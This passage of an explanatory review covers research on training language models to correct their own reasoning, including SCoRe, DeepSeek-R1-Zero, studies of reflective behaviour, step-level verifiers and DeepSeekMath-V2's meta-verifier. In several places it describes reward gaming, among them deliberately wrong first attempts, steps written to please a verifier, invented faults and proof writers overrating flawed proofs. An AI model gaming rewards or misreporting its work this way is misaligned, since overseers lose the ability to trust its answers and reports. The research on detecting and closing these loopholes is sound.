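With the bonus, the total reward is lower for changing a right answer to a wrong one than for getting both attempts wrong. The total is highest for correcting a wrong answer, so the model has an incentive to get the first attempt wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus. The second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points with the full method, but by only 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage of training.

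In one problem, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7. The trained model first calculated 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. The review prompt said only that there might be an error. On its second attempt, the model replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder. This gave a product of 24 and the correct answer, 3.

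On the 500 test problems, the model trained with SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers on its second attempt and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points in self-correction is the difference between a loss of 11.2 points before training and a gain of 4.4 after it. Most of that improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

Some of the rise in accuracy comes from reinforcement learning alone, without any reviewing. A model trained with reinforcement learning on single attempts got 61.8% of problems right on its first try, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's accuracy after two attempts. But SCoRe also passed the comparison with majority voting that Huang and colleagues had called for. With the same budget of 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 solutions,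 each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

The results for programming were better. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval, without showing it the test cases. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, as it corrected 32% of its wrong answers and broke 6% of its right ones. They trained the models for only one round of review, so further rounds may help less.

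### Backtracking inside one long answer

SCoRe separates the answer from the review, but a reasoning model can do both in one chain of thought, where it may try a method, find that it fails and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this behaviour became common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero without a separate training stage that gave the model examples of it.

For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program rewarded those that had the right final answer (or, for programming tasks, passed the tests) and followed the required format. It then compared each solution with the others in its group:

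advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are right and the reward depends only on correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

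This reward gives no credit for checking, but if solutions that include a check reach the right answer more often, training will make checks more common. During training, the model's solutions grew much longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. At one point the model began using the word "wait" much more often. In one solution from that period, it stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again.

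The increase in checking and the increase in accuracy happened in the same training run, which doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Did training create the behaviour?

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

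Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, while Llama rarely did. Llama did as well as Qwen after reinforcement learning when it was first given some examples of these behaviours, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did equally well when all the examples showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders did not help, so extra text alone was not enough.

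Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in some successful solutions. Several other studies found reflective behaviour in models before such training. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found reflective phrases in the output of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, but they were not associated with better reasoning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found signals of self-reflection in the internal activity of models not trained to reflect, and showed that altering this activity could strengthen or suppress the behaviour.

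*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that all of a trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model it was trained from. Its main argument is that the base model catches up when both models get enough attempts at each problem and only one has to succeed. That helps little if a user needs one reliable answer. A model that finds its mistake once in 200 attempts doesn't usefully correct itself, so training it to do so regularly is an improvement, even if it doesn't add a new ability.

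In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of word (or word fragment) wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions changed only about 4% of the text but raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is about nine tenths of the gain from training.

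Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model also used "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not match the gain from the later substitutions. Adding "Wait" had worked in Tsui's test, where every answer was wrong, but in ordinary use a model has to choose when to reconsider. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that much of the benefit of training comes from these choices.

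### How often a recheck changes the answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep reasoning. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied the effect of this extra reasoning in eight models, using 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each. Another model marked every point where a solution reached a possible answer. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%.

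More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Everything after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly reports that 85% to 95% of checks of any earlier result only confirmed it.

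These percentages don't measure how often the models fixed wrong answers, because most first answers were right and checking a right answer can at best confirm it. A gain of up to 3.5 points is also not far below the 4.4 that SCoRe achieved with special training. More tellingly, the models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, so much of the effort went where there was little to fix.

Training on solutions with many rechecks improves accuracy, mainly by making the first answer better. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longest solutions than with the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3 points.

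Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked more closely at the checks that reasoning models make after their first answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and included no analysis of why it might have failed.

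The researchers then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct, cut each solution off after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. This fixed 43 of them. But the researchers used the prompt only on wrong answers, so the break rate is unknown, and they did not compare the prompt with simply trying again.

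The findings above concern checks made after an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that checks in the middle of the reasoning are more common, at 19.1 per solution compared with 6.1 for the final answer. When a model replaced an earlier step after such a check, the new step was more likely to be right than the old one and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. A study that counts corrections only after the first answer misses these, which makes the first try look better than it was. Consistent with this, *FoE* (2026) found that models reflected less often and less thoroughly in later solutions within a chain than in the first.

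d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, are more sceptical about changes of course during reasoning. They trained small models by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o look for solutions in which the model abandoned one strategy for another. For their smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, 2.6% of the solutions with such a shift were right, compared with 16.4% of the others.

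That comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the shifts occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone the figures were 14% and 33%, and when the researchers compared solutions to the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points. Even this gap need not mean that shifts do harm, since a model may change course mainly when its solution is already going badly. The shifts did not become more common with training, whereas *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection and backtracking did. The studies used different models and definitions. *SRPO* counted solutions that contained certain patterns, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro required a real change of strategy.

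They also forced a second attempt by telling the model to reconsider. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers fixed and 23,500 broken. The model fixed 23.3% of its wrong answers and broke 22.8% of its right ones, so the gain came from starting with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, rather than from good judgment. At the same rates, a model that started above about 50% would have lost accuracy.

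A more structured check can do much better. *BiVerify* (2026), a method that verifies mathematical answers both forwards and backwards, corrected 261 wrong answers and made 22 right ones wrong. The forward check alone made the same 22 wrong but corrected 51 fewer. Another 27 answers became right for a time and then wrong again.

### Scoring the steps

Rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky solution the same reward as a sound one. ChatGPT's answer to the dice problem would have received full reward because its two wrong probabilities happened to differ by the right amount. One remedy is to train a verifier, often called a process reward model, that scores each step. Such a verifier can locate the mistake, which Tyen and colleagues had to do by hand. Their collection of marked chains can also be used to test step-level verifiers. GPT-4, without special training, often failed this kind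 of test.

Using such scores as a reward is risky because the model may learn to write steps that the verifier scores highly rather than correct steps. DeepSeek avoided learned verifiers for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks for this reason. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), accuracy on MATH problems collapsed early when models trained on the scores of two existing kinds of step-level verifier, but kept rising with the paper's own verifier, which ties each step's score to the final outcome. Phrases such as "let's check" also became more common with this verifier, though counting them does not show that the checks found any errors.

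A model can also be its own verifier. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge their own solutions. The models became much more accurate at this, also judged other models' solutions well, and recovered better from errors planted in the first part of a solution.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grader's grader

A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Lean can check formal proofs, but models write most proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek system that learns to write such proofs and find their faults.

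They began with the grader. From 17,503 competition problems, they generated proofs with an earlier model and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grader had to list the faults in a proof and then give a score, and its reward was

1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|

This leaves a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the grader gets the full reward for scoring it 0, even if every fault it lists is imaginary. A proof writer that relied on such a list would change correct steps and leave the faulty one alone.

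The researchers closed the loophole with a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks the first grader's report. It judges whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians again provided the training examples. The first grader's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a right score with invented faults earned little. The average rating of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier itself supplied these ratings.)

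Next came the proof writer. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second part is high only if the writer's own score is close to the grader's and the meta-verifier accepts the writer's account of the faults. If the grader gives a proof 0, a writer that rates it perfect gets nothing, while one that fully reports the fatal flaw gets 0.24. For a proof with small gaps, a writer that accurately reports them gets 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62, and one that rates the proof perfect gets at most 0.50. A perfect proof that the writer also rates perfect earns 1. The writer therefore earns more by reporting a fault than by hiding it, and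 more still by repairing it before finishing.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. At first people labelled these with the grader's help, but later the system labelled them alone. It produced many reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether to confirm those that found faults. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no faults were confirmed, it got 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones, and the researchers say that in spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

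The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early only if a proof passed all 64 checks. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

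How much of this success is due to self-correction is harder to determine. Shao and colleagues also let the model revise its proofs up to seven times on problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, and the scores rose substantially with more revisions. But those scores came from their own grader, and they had trained the model to score well with it, so some of the rise could reflect the grader's biases. The competition results don't have this weakness, but they lack a comparison in which the model uses the same amount of computation to write new proofs without checking any.

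### Where the reward comes from

Each of these methods depends on a standard for what counts as correct. The table includes Deductive Closure Training (DCT) with the model's own seed statements for contrast.

| Method | What training favours | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Right answers, with a bonus for improvement | Answer key or program tests |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Right final answers in the required format | Answer key or program tests |
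| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Sound proofs and honest self-assessment | Mathematicians' scores, later extended automatically |
| DCT with its own seeds | Statements that fit together | The model's own confidence |

A model trained with SCoRe performs intrinsic self-correction, meaning that it revises its answers at test time without outside help. But it learned to do so by having thousands of its answers checked against an answer key. If a firm misconception had led it to wrong answers, training would have penalised them repeatedly. DCT would not penalise a misconception that fits the model's other beliefs, because such a misconception passes its test.

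SCoRe and R1-Zero reward a model for matching an answer key, even if the answer doesn't follow from the written steps or the model wouldn't affirm those steps if asked. Success at correcting answers is therefore no evidence that the model has repaired a belief or that its chain entails the answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to testing these things because its grader examines the argument, but the grader judges it by mathematicians' standards rather than by the model's own beliefs.

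### Fields without an answer key

Most questions people ask have no answer key. Rewards for right answers made R1-Zero good at mathematics and programming, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* it remained limited in writing and in answering open-ended questions. For the finished model, DeepSeek added ordinary training examples for these tasks and a scoring model. The scoring model was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies, for which another DeepSeek model had judged which reply was more helpful. DeepSeek used its scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit the scoring model. The scores were based only on the final summary, so they did not reward finding an error in the reasoning.

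The clearest evidence of transfer is SCoRe's success on a second set of programming problems, which can also be checked with tests. Chen and colleagues found that some of their patterns also held for programming and for MiniMax-M2, a newer model with more effective self-monitoring, but programming is again a field with checkable answers. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's forced second attempt, which helped greatly in mathematics, raised accuracy on cryptic crosswords by less than half a percentage point, correcting 5,380 wrong answers but making 5,004 correct ones wrong.

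*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found that prompting models to review their own answers brought little or no gain, and sometimes a loss, on tasks that were hard to verify and needed little reasoning. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) likewise reported systematic failures when models reflected on an open-ended task. Training could still help on such tasks, but none of the training studies measured whether a model that had learned to correct its mathematics also made fewer mistakes in other subjects, such as law or history.

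DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests how developers might train a grader for arguments outside mathematics. Proofs in ordinary language were also hard to check automatically, but a rubric, a few expert scores and a meta-verifier to check the grader were enough to start. However, mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof works, while Weir and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about single steps of everyday science arguments, even with a careful rubric. A grader trained on such labels would learn the annotators' disagreements along with the standard, and a meta-verifier trained on the same people's judgments could not remove them.
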